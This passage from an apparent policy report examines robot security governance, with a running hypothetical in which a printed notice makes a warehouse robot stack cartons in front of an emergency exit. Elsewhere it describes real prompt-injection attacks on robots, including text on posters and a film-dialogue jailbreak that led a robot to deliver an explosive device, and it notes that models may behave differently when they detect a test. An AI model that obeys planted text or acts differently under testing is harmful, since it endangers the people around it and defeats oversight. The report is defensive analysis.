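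By this measure the notice is an attack by simple means, and a level 2 system ought to withstand it. IEC 62443 also requires a component to validate the content of any input that directly affects its actions, which seems to apply here. A component can validate a temperature reading by checking that the number is within a plausible range, but to validate a photograph of a carton it would have to work out whether the lettering is an instruction and whether the robot should follow it. An assessor could insist on this, but the standard does not explain how to do it, and Karne and Balaji's tests of text guards show how difficult such judgements are.

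ISO has been preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, such as humanoids. One basic problem is how to stop them safely. Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe, but a humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto someone. An attacker who can trigger a stop could exploit this, although attacks are not the main subject of the work.

### Certifying a learned controller

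The document closest to the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. It sorts AI into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards. For the second, they need additional methods to show that it has the properties they want. For the third, no known methods are sufficient. The report also distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that works near one. A technical report contains guidance, not requirements, so nobody can certify a robot against it. ISO and IEC have been working on a more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

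None of these laws or standards gives a procedure for certifying that a learned controller can resist an attacker. As partial substitutes, a notified body can examine a learned safety function, and an IEC 62443 assessor can certify how a company develops its software or that a component checks passwords. A robot that obeys the notice could still correctly receive either kind of certificate.

It's easier to see why if we try to apply the usual safety figures. Many robot safety functions have to reach performance level d in the standard ISO 13849, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Engineers can calculate this from the known failure rates of switches and relays. A neural network's parameters have no failure rates, so a tester would have to observe the whole system. As with repeated trials of a notice, *n* hours without a failure put the rate below about 3/*n*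 per hour with 95% confidence, if failures are random. Showing that it is below one in a million therefore takes

*n* = 3 / 0.000001 = 3,000,000 hours.

That is about 342 years for one robot running day and night, or more than 11 years for a fleet of 30. Any retraining would restart the count. Simulation could shorten the time if it were accurate enough.

Even a successful test would not show how well the robot resists attackers, because the calculation assumes that failures occur at random and attackers choose their notices deliberately. Security assessors rely on red teaming instead. A certificate based on red teaming could state who attacked the robot, for how long and with what access. This would be less reassuring than a failure rate, but it would accurately describe what the test had shown.

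### The United States and China

The United States places more of the responsibility on employers. It has no federal safety standard specifically for robots, so the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relies on general rules, including an employer's duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The American version of ISO 10218, published in 2025 as ANSI/A3 R15.06, is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it. An employer must tell OSHA about a death within eight hours and about an amputation or a worker's admission to hospital within 24 hours. These deadlines apply whether or not anyone attacked the machine, but they don't cover incidents without injury, such as a blocked exit.

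Recent US federal documents on AI security mainly recommend measures rather than require them. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about threats to AI. NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, published in December 2025, is voluntary guidance.

China's reporting rules are stricter than the EU's in that they cover security flaws nobody has exploited. Since 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its network product has had to report it to the industry ministry within two days. Under measures that took effect in November 2025, network operators must also report serious cybersecurity incidents, within four hours in many cases and within one hour for critical infrastructure. Critics of the 2021 rule object that it gives the state early knowledge of flaws that state hackers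 could use.

China has also begun to write standards specifically for these machines. In early 2026, a committee under the industry ministry published a framework of standards for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, with a section on safety and ethics. The framework lists the standards China intends to have, many of which still have to be written.

### A notice in September 2028

Suppose a German warehouse company buys its robot in August 2028, when all four EU laws apply and the delegated act has come into force on schedule. The robot maker bought the VLA model from a separate developer. On Monday 4 September, the shift supervisor finds cartons in front of the emergency exit, with the notice still taped to one of them. Nobody is hurt. She photographs the notice and sends it to the robot maker, whose engineers reproduce the behaviour. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday they conclude that someone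 has deliberately exploited a flaw in the robot.

The CRA's deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Commission's guidance interprets this as the point when an initial assessment gives a reasonable degree of certainty. The guidance, published in July 2026, is not binding, but authorities are likely to follow it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). In this case the deadlines run from Tuesday afternoon. Suppose also that the developer has a retrained model ready on 16 October.

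| Who reports | To whom | By when | Only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | National incident response team and ENISA, through one platform | Early warning by 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 September; fuller notification by 3 p.m. on Friday 8 September; final report by 30 October, 14 days after the remedy is available | The notice exploited a "vulnerability" |
| Robot maker | Affected customers | No fixed number of hours | Same condition |
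| Robot maker | Model developer | On identifying the flaw; no fixed number of hours | The model is a component of the robot |
| Robot maker, or the importer of a foreign robot | Market surveillance authority for machinery | Immediately | It has reason to think that the robot breaks the Machinery Regulation and endangers people |
| Robot maker | Authority named in the delegated act | Not yet known | The model is high-risk and the incident is serious |
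| Model developer | Incident response team and ENISA | Same intervals, from when it becomes aware | It also sells the model as a separate product |
| Warehouse company | National incident response team or authority | First warning within 24 hours | The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law covers the company and the incident is significant |
| Warehouse company | Data protection authority | 72 hours | The attack also caused a personal data breach that puts people at risk |

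A manufacturer that misses the CRA's reporting deadlines risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The first row is therefore the most important, but it is unclear whether its condition is met. The robot has a weakness and a malicious person has used it, which suggests that the robot maker must report. But the CRA's recitals describe active exploitation as a "security breach" and give weaknesses in identification and authentication as examples. The robot maker's lawyers could argue that there was no breach and the model made a mistake. A cautious company would report anyway, since the CRA allows voluntary reports and reporting does not in itself increase its liability.

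If the attacker had instead altered the model file on the robot maker's update server, the case would be much less open to dispute. The CRA separately requires reports of severe incidents, and its recitals give malicious code in an update channel as an example. The final report would then be due one month after the 72-hour notification, even without a remedy. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available, so it may never fall due if the developer can't fix the model.

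Information about the attack also spreads unevenly. The robot maker has to warn its own affected customers. If a second manufacturer uses the same model in a different robot, its customers will hear only if the developer or an authority passes the warning on. Nobody has to report a researcher's demonstration of the same attack, because the CRA exempts flaws found in good-faith testing.

The warehouse company has the fewest duties to report, although it is the first to learn of the attack. A European directive from 1989 requires employers to keep emergency exits clear at all times, so the supervisor must have the cartons moved, but she doesn't have to tell the robot maker why they were there. If she throws the notice away and reports a stacking error, or reports nothing, the robot maker never becomes aware of an attack and none of its deadlines begins.

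## How did the car and process industries bring safety and security together?

Carmakers and process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, employed safety engineers long before anyone could attack their machines over a network. When such attacks became possible, both industries had to decide how those engineers would work with security specialists. They began doing this before the robot industry did, so their experience gives some idea of what helps the two groups work together and how long that takes.

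### A security flaw becomes a safety recall

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek revealed that they had taken remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while someone else drove it on an elevated motorway in St. Louis. They got in through the car's radio, which was connected to a mobile network. Tom's Guide's *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Cars for Remote-Hack Fix* reports that Fiat Chrysler had already released an update but had not publicised it or the flaw, so few owners had a reason to install it.

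NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, received the researchers' report on 20 July, according to its *ODI Resume* (2015). The mobile carrier closed the remote route into the cars on 22 July, and the next day Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The recall was formally voluntary, but *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) cites a report that the company acted under government pressure.

NHTSA, the US regulator, had no complaints, crashes or injuries on file, and FCA US, Fiat Chrysler's American company, knew of no attack outside research. FCA's letter to owners, *Radio Security Vulnerability*, nevertheless calls the flaw "a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety". The recall system used for faulty brakes and airbags therefore applied to a security flaw, even though no part had broken. Harman International had made the radios, as *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004* notes, but the carmaker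 carried out the recall. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked and planned to ask Harman whether it had supplied similar units for other vehicles.

The recall came three days after the report, but Fiat Chrysler already had the update, so the repair was slower than that interval suggests. The regulator did follow up the recall, whereas the published accounts of Unitree's Bluetooth flaw mention no regulator. If a regulator could ask a model developer which other robots use the same model, it would also help to warn other warehouses about the notice on the carton.

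### Separate standards for faults, shortcomings and attacks

At the time of the Jeep demonstration, carmakers had a functional safety standard, ISO 26262, but no international standard for cybersecurity. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025) traces the standards that followed. An American guide to car cybersecurity, SAE J3061, appeared in 2016, and ISO/SAE 21434 replaced it in 2021. ISO 21448, which followed in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation.

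| Standard | Cause of harm | Example in a car | Comparable event in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011) | A fault in electronics or software | A short circuit disables the brake computer | A joint sensor fails and the arm swings too far |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | A shortcoming of a system that has no fault | A camera misreads a muddy speed sign | The model mistakes a crushed carton for rubbish |
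| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | A deliberate attack | An intruder sends false brake commands | An intruder alters the model on the update server |

The notice on the carton falls between the last two rows. The model has no fault but isn't good enough at telling an instruction from a label, and ISO 21448 addresses that kind of shortcoming. However, somebody exploited the shortcoming on purpose, and ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards. Carmakers have the same difficulty with road signs. ISO 21448 covers a camera misreading a sign because of mud, but the same misreading counts as an attack if a vandal's sticker causes it. Engineers may need to make the same improvements to the camera's software in both cases.

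UN Regulation 155, which a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted in 2020, makes manufacturers responsible for cybersecurity, which standards alone don't do. Each manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system and show an approval authority how it identifies risks during design, manages those that come from suppliers, and watches for attacks on cars already on the road. The system's certificate lasts up to three years, and the manufacturer must report on its monitoring at least once a year. Without approval, it cannot sell a new type of car in the countries that apply the regulation. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024, nine years after the Jeep demonstration in the United States, which does not apply it.

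The regulation therefore gives the authority one company to question, however many suppliers contributed to the car. It doesn't specify how that company's safety and security engineers should work together.

### How hazard analysis and threat analysis exchange results

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to work out what could go wrong by accident and how bad it would be, and security engineers use threat analysis to do the same for attacks. According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), security engineers following ISO/SAE 21434 first define the item they are studying and the assets worth protecting. They then describe the damage that could result, the threats that could cause it, and the path an attacker would take.

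*Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) explains why safety and security analyses need each other's results. Security engineers need to know the hazards to judge which attacks matter most, and attacks can undermine the assumptions behind a safety assessment. A safeguard against one problem can create another.

Take a hypothetical car with an automatic emergency brake. The camera and the radar each report obstacles to a brake computer, which brakes hard only if both report one. The safety engineers identify a hazard: the car brakes on an empty motorway and the vehicle behind hits it. Suppose each sensor has a one-in-10,000 chance of reporting a phantom obstacle in any hour. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so in the same hour is

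0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million, and the safety engineers are satisfied.

The safety engineers pass the hazard to the security engineers, who ask how someone could cause it deliberately. Both sensors send their messages through one gateway, a computer that connects the car's internal networks. An intruder who controls the gateway can forge both messages, so a single break-in could cause the hazard without two unlikely errors. The safety engineers now have to revise their assessment, because the figure of one in 100 million doesn't account for a deliberate attack.

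The security engineers propose that each sensor attach a cryptographic code to its messages and that the brake computer discard any message without a valid code. This goes back to the safety engineers, who find two problems. Checking the code takes time. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a delay of 20 milliseconds adds

30 × 0.020 = 0.6 metres

to the stopping distance. And if a garage replaces the radar without installing the right key, the brake computer will discard genuine warnings and fail to brake for a real obstacle. The two teams might agree on a maximum delay and a dashboard warning when several codes in a row are invalid. Had they worked separately, each could have produced a correct analysis of its own part and the car would still have been dangerous.

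Threat analysis is now routine for carmakers. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses language models to automate some of it. In four car projects, the software identified 11 critical attack paths, which testers confirmed and the manufacturers and suppliers then fixed. Such an analysis can therefore find real weaknesses, but these results don't show how many it missed.

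Its weakest step is estimating how feasible an attack is. ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example approaches. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, show that two of them rate the feasibility of every attack that needs physical access as "very low", whatever the design of the part, while the third can give the same attack any of four ratings. The problem would be worse for the warehouse than for the electronics they studied. An analyst who counted taping a notice to a carton as physical access could rate it among the least feasible attacks, although it requires only paper and tape.

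An article for the World Economic Forum (2021) rejects any estimate of how likely a cyberattack is. It argues that an organisation should choose scenarios from real attacks and from the worst possible consequences, then decide whether to prepare for each. This avoids giving false precision to guesses about an attacker. But a company with a limited budget still has to rank the scenarios, if only by how much harm each would do and how much it would cost to prevent.

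### Triton and the refinery's safety system

Many process plants have a safety instrumented system, which monitors conditions such as pressure and temperature and shuts the process down when they exceed safe limits. Engineers keep it separate from the computers that run the plant so that it still works if those computers fail.

In June 2017, one of these systems shut down part of Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and chemical complex in Saudi Arabia. Everything else seemed to be working normally. E&E News reports that specialists from Schneider Electric, which made the system, tested it on site and took a controller back to their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

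On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems halted part of the plant again. This time engineers looked further and noticed strange traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. Investigators found malware, later named Triton, that had compromised at least six safety controllers. The plant stayed down for more than a week. Analysts now regard the June investigation as a missed chance to find the intruders.

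According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the intruders designed Triton to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal, but a fault in their attack triggered both shutdowns. The charges against the Russian government employee accused over the attack remain allegations.

The specialists who examined the controller in June were looking for a broken part, which was reasonable because equipment breaks far more often than it is attacked. But their test could only show that the controller was working properly. It could not rule out tampering. A warehouse supervisor who records the blocked exit as a stacking error makes a similar mistake.

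Triton also undermined the older assumption that safety analysts could exclude cases in which several components fail at once. In September 2017, Langner (2017), an industrial security specialist, criticised analysts for excluding these cases on the grounds that nobody had seen them happen. An attacker can cause such failures deliberately. The intruders at Petro Rabigh had reached both the plant's control system and its safety system, so they might have been able to create a dangerous condition and disable the protection against it.

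The process industry's rules had begun to change before Triton. RVS, a German group that studies system safety, points out that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, left security policies and services outside its scope. But the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the version for process plants, required a security risk assessment of the safety system and a design that could withstand the identified risks. In March 2017 the UK's Health and Safety Executive published cybersecurity guidance for its inspectors. The agency describes cybersecurity as part of a plant's overall safety.

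A standard published in 2016 could hardly have transformed existing refineries by the following summer. It was also hard to apply. Cusimano and Gale (2018), in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, complain that the guidance documents it recommends run to 479 pages without concisely explaining what to do. Triton mainly gave safety engineers a real case, and with it a reason to treat an unexplained shutdown as a possible attack and call in a security specialist before restarting.

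### Analysing hazards and attacks together

In co-engineering, safety and security engineers go further than exchanging results and analyse accidental hazards and deliberate attacks in a single process. One method is STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson developed from Leveson's safety method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

*Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) explains that older safety methods look for chains of failed parts. STPA instead looks at control loops, in which a controller gives commands to something and receives feedback about it. An accident happens when this control is inadequate, so the method suits cases like the notice, where every part works. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) divides STPA into three steps, which a team could apply to the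 warehouse as follows.

The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent, such as deaths in a fire, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a blocked exit. It then draws the control structure. The supervisor gives the model a job, the model sends movement commands to the low-level controller, and the controller drives the arm. Camera images go back to the model, and a count of finished cartons goes back to the supervisor. The drawing already shows a weakness, because the supervisor can learn from the count how many cartons the robot has moved but not where they are.

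Next, the team works out when each command would be unsafe. A command can do harm if somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, "Put the carton down here" is safe at a shelf but unsafe in front of the exit.

Finally, the team works out how each unsafe command could come about. STPA was designed to find accidental causes, and STPA-Sec adds deliberate ones.

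| Command | When it is unsafe | Possible accidental cause | Possible deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: put the carton down here | "Here" is in front of the exit | The model mistakes the space for a shelf bay | A notice tells robots to stack cartons there |
| Supervisor: stop the robot | She doesn't give it in time | The carton count looks normal | An intruder falsifies the warnings she receives |
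| Developer: install the new model | Nobody has tested it in this building | The schedule leaves no time | An intruder has altered the model |

The team can then choose safeguards that work whatever the cause. Marking the exit as a forbidden zone would prevent the unsafe placement, and a camera view of the stacked cartons would let the supervisor see when to stop the robot. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes STPA-Sec as controlling a system's vulnerabilities instead of trying to avoid threats. The team therefore doesn't have to guess who might want the exit blocked. A later version, STPA-SafeSec, also matches the abstract drawing to real components, so the team would identify the computer and cable that carry the carton count.

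Analysing safety and security together can also reveal measures that conflict. For example, security staff may want a door locked, while safety staff want people to be able to open it in a fire. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes work by Pereira and colleagues that combines STPA with a US guide to security risks to find such conflicts.

Like forbidden zones, STPA-Sec depends on somebody thinking of hazards such as the blocked exit in advance, which is harder for a robot that can do hundreds of tasks. The analysis also depends on knowing how a controller represents the thing it controls, which engineers cannot look up in an end-to-end VLA model.

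There is no good evidence that the method prevents attacks either. *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems* (2020), a research review, found STPA and its relatives in seven studies, second only to mathematical methods of proof. That small count measures only researchers' interest. There is also a case against merging the safety and security analyses. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) proposes that each profession keep its own process and exchange information with the other, partly because each has detailed knowledge that the other lacks.

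### What the two professions say about working together

For *Regulating digitisation of critical infrastructures* (2022), Michalec, Milyaeva and Rashid interviewed 30 cybersecurity practitioners in 2020 and 2021 about British rules for essential services such as water, energy and transport. They found some progress, such as organisations beginning to report security incidents and safety accidents together. But the practitioners could not simply copy safety methods, because records of equipment failures don't show what an adversary may do next.

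The regulators' assessment framework described the results an organisation should achieve and let it choose the methods, to discourage box-ticking. Some organisations used it as a checklist anyway, because they didn't understand their industrial equipment and its security risks well enough to make their own judgements. Michalec and colleagues recommend agreeing on a set of basic improvements first. They also warn regulators about cultural differences, such as safety engineers' prescriptive thinking and security practitioners' secrecy.

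Evripidou and Watson interviewed 72 practitioners from 49 companies for *Understanding Operational Technology Personnel’s Mindsets and Their Effect on Cybersecurity Perceptions*. Interviewees described plants where staff routinely report hazards and anyone may stop a job that looks unsafe without fear of punishment. Few plants had similar practices for security. An unsafe act can injure someone immediately, whereas an insecure one usually has no visible effect. One interviewee, who had investigated fatal explosions, had heard people dismiss the risk of explosions with the same argument others used about cyberattacks, that none had happened before.

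Training and career paths help keep the professions apart. Apprenticeships and engineering degrees have usually left out cybersecurity, so engineers can reach senior posts without learning any. Some then accept high security risks or dismiss the safeguards. Companies retrain engineers as security specialists, but consultancies often hire them away.

Both studies relied on people who work in cybersecurity, which biases them in the same way. At least 45 of Evripidou and Watson's interviewees had considerable experience of engineering or automation in industrial plants, but the researchers did not interview current plant staff as such. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) asked safety specialists about their relationship with security specialists and got 95 answers. They agreed that the two professions rarely interact when setting a system's requirements or checking its safety, and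 that this harms safety work. The finding is more credible because people in both professions agree on it. It also suggests that many safety and security specialists were still working separately a year or more after Triton, and after IEC 61511 began to require security assessments.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A car has the narrow task of following a road without hitting anything, so its designers can treat almost any contact as a failure. A general-purpose robot has to touch things to be useful, and the same grip may be right for a carton and wrong for a person's arm. Danger is even simpler to measure in a process plant, where a safety system can compare pressure with a fixed limit, but no gauge measures whether a carton is in the wrong place.

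Control Engineering's *How to create a physical AI security, safety framework* notes that cutting the power is also a safe response in most plants but may not be for a robot. It still recommends starting from IEC 61508 and the methods that plants use to manage security from design to disposal. This is reasonable for networks, updates and power supplies, where a robot resembles other industrial equipment.

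Carmakers also limit the problem by defining the conditions in which an automated system may operate, such as motorways in good weather. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, recommends the same for robots, for example by restricting a machine to mapped warehouse aisles. Such limits would help with a robot that only moves cartons, because engineers could list the places where cartons may go. The more tasks a buyer expects from one robot, the less such a list can exclude. Exponent's advice also covers only part of what carmakers learned, because it divides safety into faults, shortcomings of the intended function and risks specific to AI, and leaves out deliberate attacks.

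Carmakers and refineries at first had to connect only two professions, safety and security, which takes one working relationship. Adding AI safety raises that to three relationships, and each profession's analysis may depend on both of the others. If a security engineer at the warehouse wanted to rate the threat posed by the notice, she would need a safety engineer to tell her what happens when the exit is blocked and an AI tester to tell her how often the model obeys printed instructions. The safety engineer's answer might stay valid for the life of the building, but the AI tester's could change with the next model update.

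## What arrangements have been proposed to close the gap?

Proposals for connecting the three professions include training new people, changing how engineers build and inspect robots, changing the law, and having companies share information about attacks. Nearly all date from 2025 or 2026, and hardly anyone has tried them yet. Their supporters have good evidence that people can mislead robots, but much less evidence that any particular remedy works.

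### Training people for a new field

The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* argues that the safety of robot foundation models should become a research field of its own. The institute, a new non-profit, estimates that companies have raised more than $18.7 billion for robot foundation models and humanoid robots, while dedicated funding for their safety "rounds to zero". This comparison is a little unfair, because the $18.7 billion also pays for motors, factories and any safety engineers the companies employ. The institute has a seed grant from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and is asking the public for donations.

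The institute's main programme is a 12-week fellowship, and it doesn't plan to be a research laboratory. One or two experienced researchers guide each group of fellows, who receive a stipend, computing power and access to real robots. Lack of access to robots keeps many people out of the subject. A newcomer can often study a language model with a paid account and an ordinary graphics card, but few university groups have a robot, a good simulator and enough computing power.

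Two of the five example research topics are directly about attacks. One is jailbreaks and prompt injection against robots, which would include the notice on the carton. The other is the security of robot fleets, including poisoned training data and tampering through suppliers. The institute points out that a single compromised model or update channel would affect many machines at once.

It chose to run a fellowship rather than hire its own researchers because five good researchers would probably have done good work elsewhere, whereas thirty fellows a year could spread through companies and universities. The fellowship is modelled on MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with AI safety mentors and whose former participants now work at many AI laboratories. But some fellows would also have entered the field anyway, and knowing where MATS participants went doesn't show where they would have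 gone without it.

The institute plans to measure its success by how many people have started working on the subject and by the quality of shared tools such as benchmarks and courses. To make the first measure more convincing, it could compare the careers of its fellows with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place. Even a large difference would show only that the field had grown, and an operator would still not know whether anyone had tested its robot with a misleading notice.

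The institute also plans two workshops a year at robotics conferences and a free online course in 2027. Some workshops would hold contests, such as one in which teams look for the smallest change to a robot's camera image or instruction that makes the robot act unsafely. Judges would score both the size of the change and the seriousness of the result. The scoring needs care because a printed notice, which alters a large part of the image, might score worse than a change to a few pixels, even though an attacker in a warehouse could use the notice much more easily.

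### What the workshops have produced so far

Haon (2026), in *[CFP] CoRL 2026*, invited short papers for the institute's first workshop, on 12 November 2026 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, Texas. The topics included robot jailbreaks, monitoring of robots in use and safety benchmarks. The call also welcomed negative results, which could help researchers avoid repeating one another's failures. The workshop does not appear to have published its conclusions.

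The conference as a whole gave some support to the view that the subject is less urgent. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from Austin, found progress in benchmark scores and hardware but concluded that general-purpose robots are still a long way off. If so, the new field has more time. But the warehouse robot only has to move cartons, and companies already use VLA systems for that kind of work.

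An earlier workshop on safe physical AI was due to be held in Bremen in August 2026, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The programme was to include short papers, posters, mentoring and a panel, and aimed to develop shared concepts, lists of risks and evaluation methods. The workshop does not seem to have produced a shared list of risks yet.

The institute says that robot safety lacks the regular, focused meetings that helped set priorities for language models. Individual meetings are no longer scarce, though. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, held a workshop on safe embodied robots in 2025. The University of Bonn's *Beyond Physical Safety in Intelligent Robots (Besafe) Workshop proposal accepted* announces another for 2026, at a conference on how people and robots interact. These meetings may still lack continuity, such as a list of open problems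 carried from one to the next.

### Could the new field become a fourth separate group?

A new field could develop its own conferences and vocabulary and have as little contact with the three professions as they have with one another. The Bremen workshop gives some reason for concern. IJCAI's page says it will bring together researchers from robotics, deep learning, AI safety, planning and AI governance, but doesn't mention cybersecurity. The page lists a specialism for each of the 17 programme committee members, and none is cybersecurity, though several members work on law or ethics and one works at an AI safety organisation. One invited speaker, George Pappas, works on secure physical systems. None of the four speakers Haon announced for Austin comes from a cybersecurity organisation.

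The same people also appear repeatedly. Alexander Robey helped to organise the Bremen workshop and is an author of two of the main proposals below, and Andrea Bajcsy was listed as a speaker for both Bremen and Austin. A small group can agree on priorities quickly, but it may overestimate how widely others share them.

The tone of some AI safety writing could also keep engineers away. The forum post *open questions in physical ai safety* says that current work "guards the wrong layer" because it prevents bumps and pokes, which the post calls a solved problem. Many robotics engineers would disagree. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots.

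The founders have partly anticipated this objection. The institute plans to hold its workshops at conferences roboticists already attend, and its fellows need no experience in safety research. These measures should help it reach roboticists, but they do little to reach the people who run a company's network or a factory's safety system. The institute could recruit some of those people as mentors or hold one of its contests at a security conference.

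### Testing real robots from outside

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson are launching Convergent Robotics, an independent laboratory that will attack robot foundation models on real machines and share its findings with robot companies and standards bodies. This addresses the missing camera test. In the warehouse example, such a laboratory could build a short aisle with a mock exit, run a few hundred cartons with differently worded notices past the robot, and send the results to the model's developer.

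They want real robots because they expect advanced models to recognise a simulation as a test and behave differently in it. Researchers have seen language models do this, but for robots it is still a prediction. A simpler reason to use real machines is that simulation gave the wrong refusal rate for some of the models in Sun and colleagues' experiment, whatever the cause.

Alt and colleagues also describe real-world trials in which text on posters and bags got past robots' language-based safeguards, even when the lighting, distance and viewing angle changed. They give no success rates, but the trials are better evidence than RT-2's response to symbols that the notice on the carton is a realistic threat.

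Outside testing depends on access and money. A laboratory paid by robot makers has a reason to be lenient with them, while one that relies on donors may have to buy each robot and test it without access to the model's parameters. Other companies still have to fix the flaws a laboratory finds, and they may disagree about whose job that is.

Another objection is that safety research may speed up the development of more capable robots. A test that shows where a robot misreads a scene also shows its developer what to improve, and a safer robot is easier to sell. Alt and colleagues accept that this can happen. They reply that researchers can advance safety faster than capabilities by choosing carefully which topics to study and which results to publish, but they offer no measurements to support this. Withholding results would also prevent integrators and operators from testing for attacks that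 researchers keep secret.

The objection is fairly weak when applied to the notice. Teaching a robot to ignore instructions from strangers adds little to what it can do, and companies are already spending billions of dollars on capabilities. Safety measures can even reduce performance. On IS-Bench, a benchmark cited by Alt and colleagues, making a model reason about safety before acting made it safer but substantially worse at its tasks. The objection is stronger for general research on how robots understand their surroundings, because they need that understanding for almost everything they do.

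### Putting safeguards at several points in the robot

In a 2026 paper in *Science Robotics*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues ask engineers to change the robot itself. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), they argue that the methods used to align chatbots are not enough because the safety of a robot's action depends on its surroundings. They recommend clearer written rules for the model, checks at several stages between the instruction and the movement, and training data that includes information about safety.

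The written rules would be part of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. This suits a model that plans tasks in words, but it may have no effect on a VLA model trained only on short commands, such as OpenVLA-OFT in Karne and Balaji's tests.

Checks at several stages should help most when, unlike Karne and Balaji's text guards, they don't share a weakness. Separate checks on the plan, the scene and the movement are less likely to fail together. In the warehouse, the scene check would need information identifying the door as an emergency exit, and the integrator is the company best placed to provide it.

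Safety in the training data has the best experimental support of the three, because examples of refusal nearly eliminated harmful completions on the real arm in HazardArena. The method would be harder to use on a large scale. Tech Times' *ICRA 2026 Day 2* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's public collection now holds more than 58,000 user-contributed robot datasets. A developer who trains on such data would have to add examples of hazards and check that nobody had planted harmful ones.

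Penn Engineering's article describes an attack that supports the paper's diagnosis. Researchers got a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting their instructions as film dialogue. The attack shows that one set of safeguards failed, but not how well the three recommended ones would work together. Model developers would pay for most of the training, and robot makers and integrators would pay for many of the checks.

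In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando (2026), a researcher at Panasonic, proposes dividing the system between the cloud, nearby computers and the robot, and separating authority over safety from the model. The proposal includes an "Action Proposal Contract". In the warehouse, under an arrangement of this kind, the model could propose putting a carton at a certain spot, and separate software would accept or refuse.

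This arrangement would partly restore the boundary that end-to-end models removed. The developer could be responsible for the proposals and the robot maker or integrator for the decision to accept them, so an investigator would know where to start. But software that checks only speed and collisions would accept the spot in front of the exit. Ando's paper is a roadmap, so someone still has to build such a system and test it by attacking it.

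### Repairing the software that robots share

An effort to improve the security of ROS came up in the forum thread that RoboticsTehnologis started. The effort belongs to the Open Source Robotics Alliance, which supports the software. The alliance doesn't seem to have published a plan or a date for it.

Security work on shared software is worth funding because one repair can protect many robots. The LeRobot flaw shows why volunteers and researchers may not do this work without help. Tech Times reports that in June 2026 a fix was in the project's public code but not yet in a stable release, and that the project's technical lead, Steven Palma, acknowledged that LeRobot had historically put research ahead of security. A paid security team for such projects would address this directly. Robot makers would be the natural funders because they build the code into their products, but each can wait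 for another to pay.

Better security for ROS would make it harder to forge messages between a robot's programs, but it would not affect the notice.

### One inspection for safety, security and AI

A robot maker may now have to take the same machine to a functional safety assessor, a security tester and an AI specialist. NVIDIA, which makes chips and models for robots, has set up a laboratory that combines these inspections. FORT Robotics (2026), a member of the laboratory, says in a press release that the laboratory verifies functional safety, cybersecurity and "AI compliance" within one framework, and that ANAB, a US accreditation board, has accredited it.

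Joint inspection could catch conflicts that separate inspections miss. For example, a security tester might want the robot to stop whenever it loses its connection to the server. A safety assessor could point out that the robot may be holding a crate at that moment, and the two could resolve the conflict before the robot goes on sale.

Accreditation shows that an outside body has judged an inspection laboratory competent and impartial enough to do its work, but the laboratory may still lack valid tests for some dangers. No accepted standard limits how often a robot may obey a misleading notice. Independence is also a concern, because NVIDIA benefits when robots that use its products reach the market. In most such schemes, the robot makers pay for inspection, which gives any laboratory a reason to keep them as customers.

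FORT Robotics announced a related safeguard in the same release. Cameras mounted on the building monitor the robots and the people around them, and the system adjusts what the robots may do. FORT promotes it largely as a way to avoid needless slowdowns, but a camera above the emergency exit could also detect cartons piling up there, a problem the robot's own limits cannot solve. If the camera fed a large AI model, the notice might mislead that model too. A simple program that only checks whether the floor is clear would not have this weakness.

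### Extending the existing professions instead

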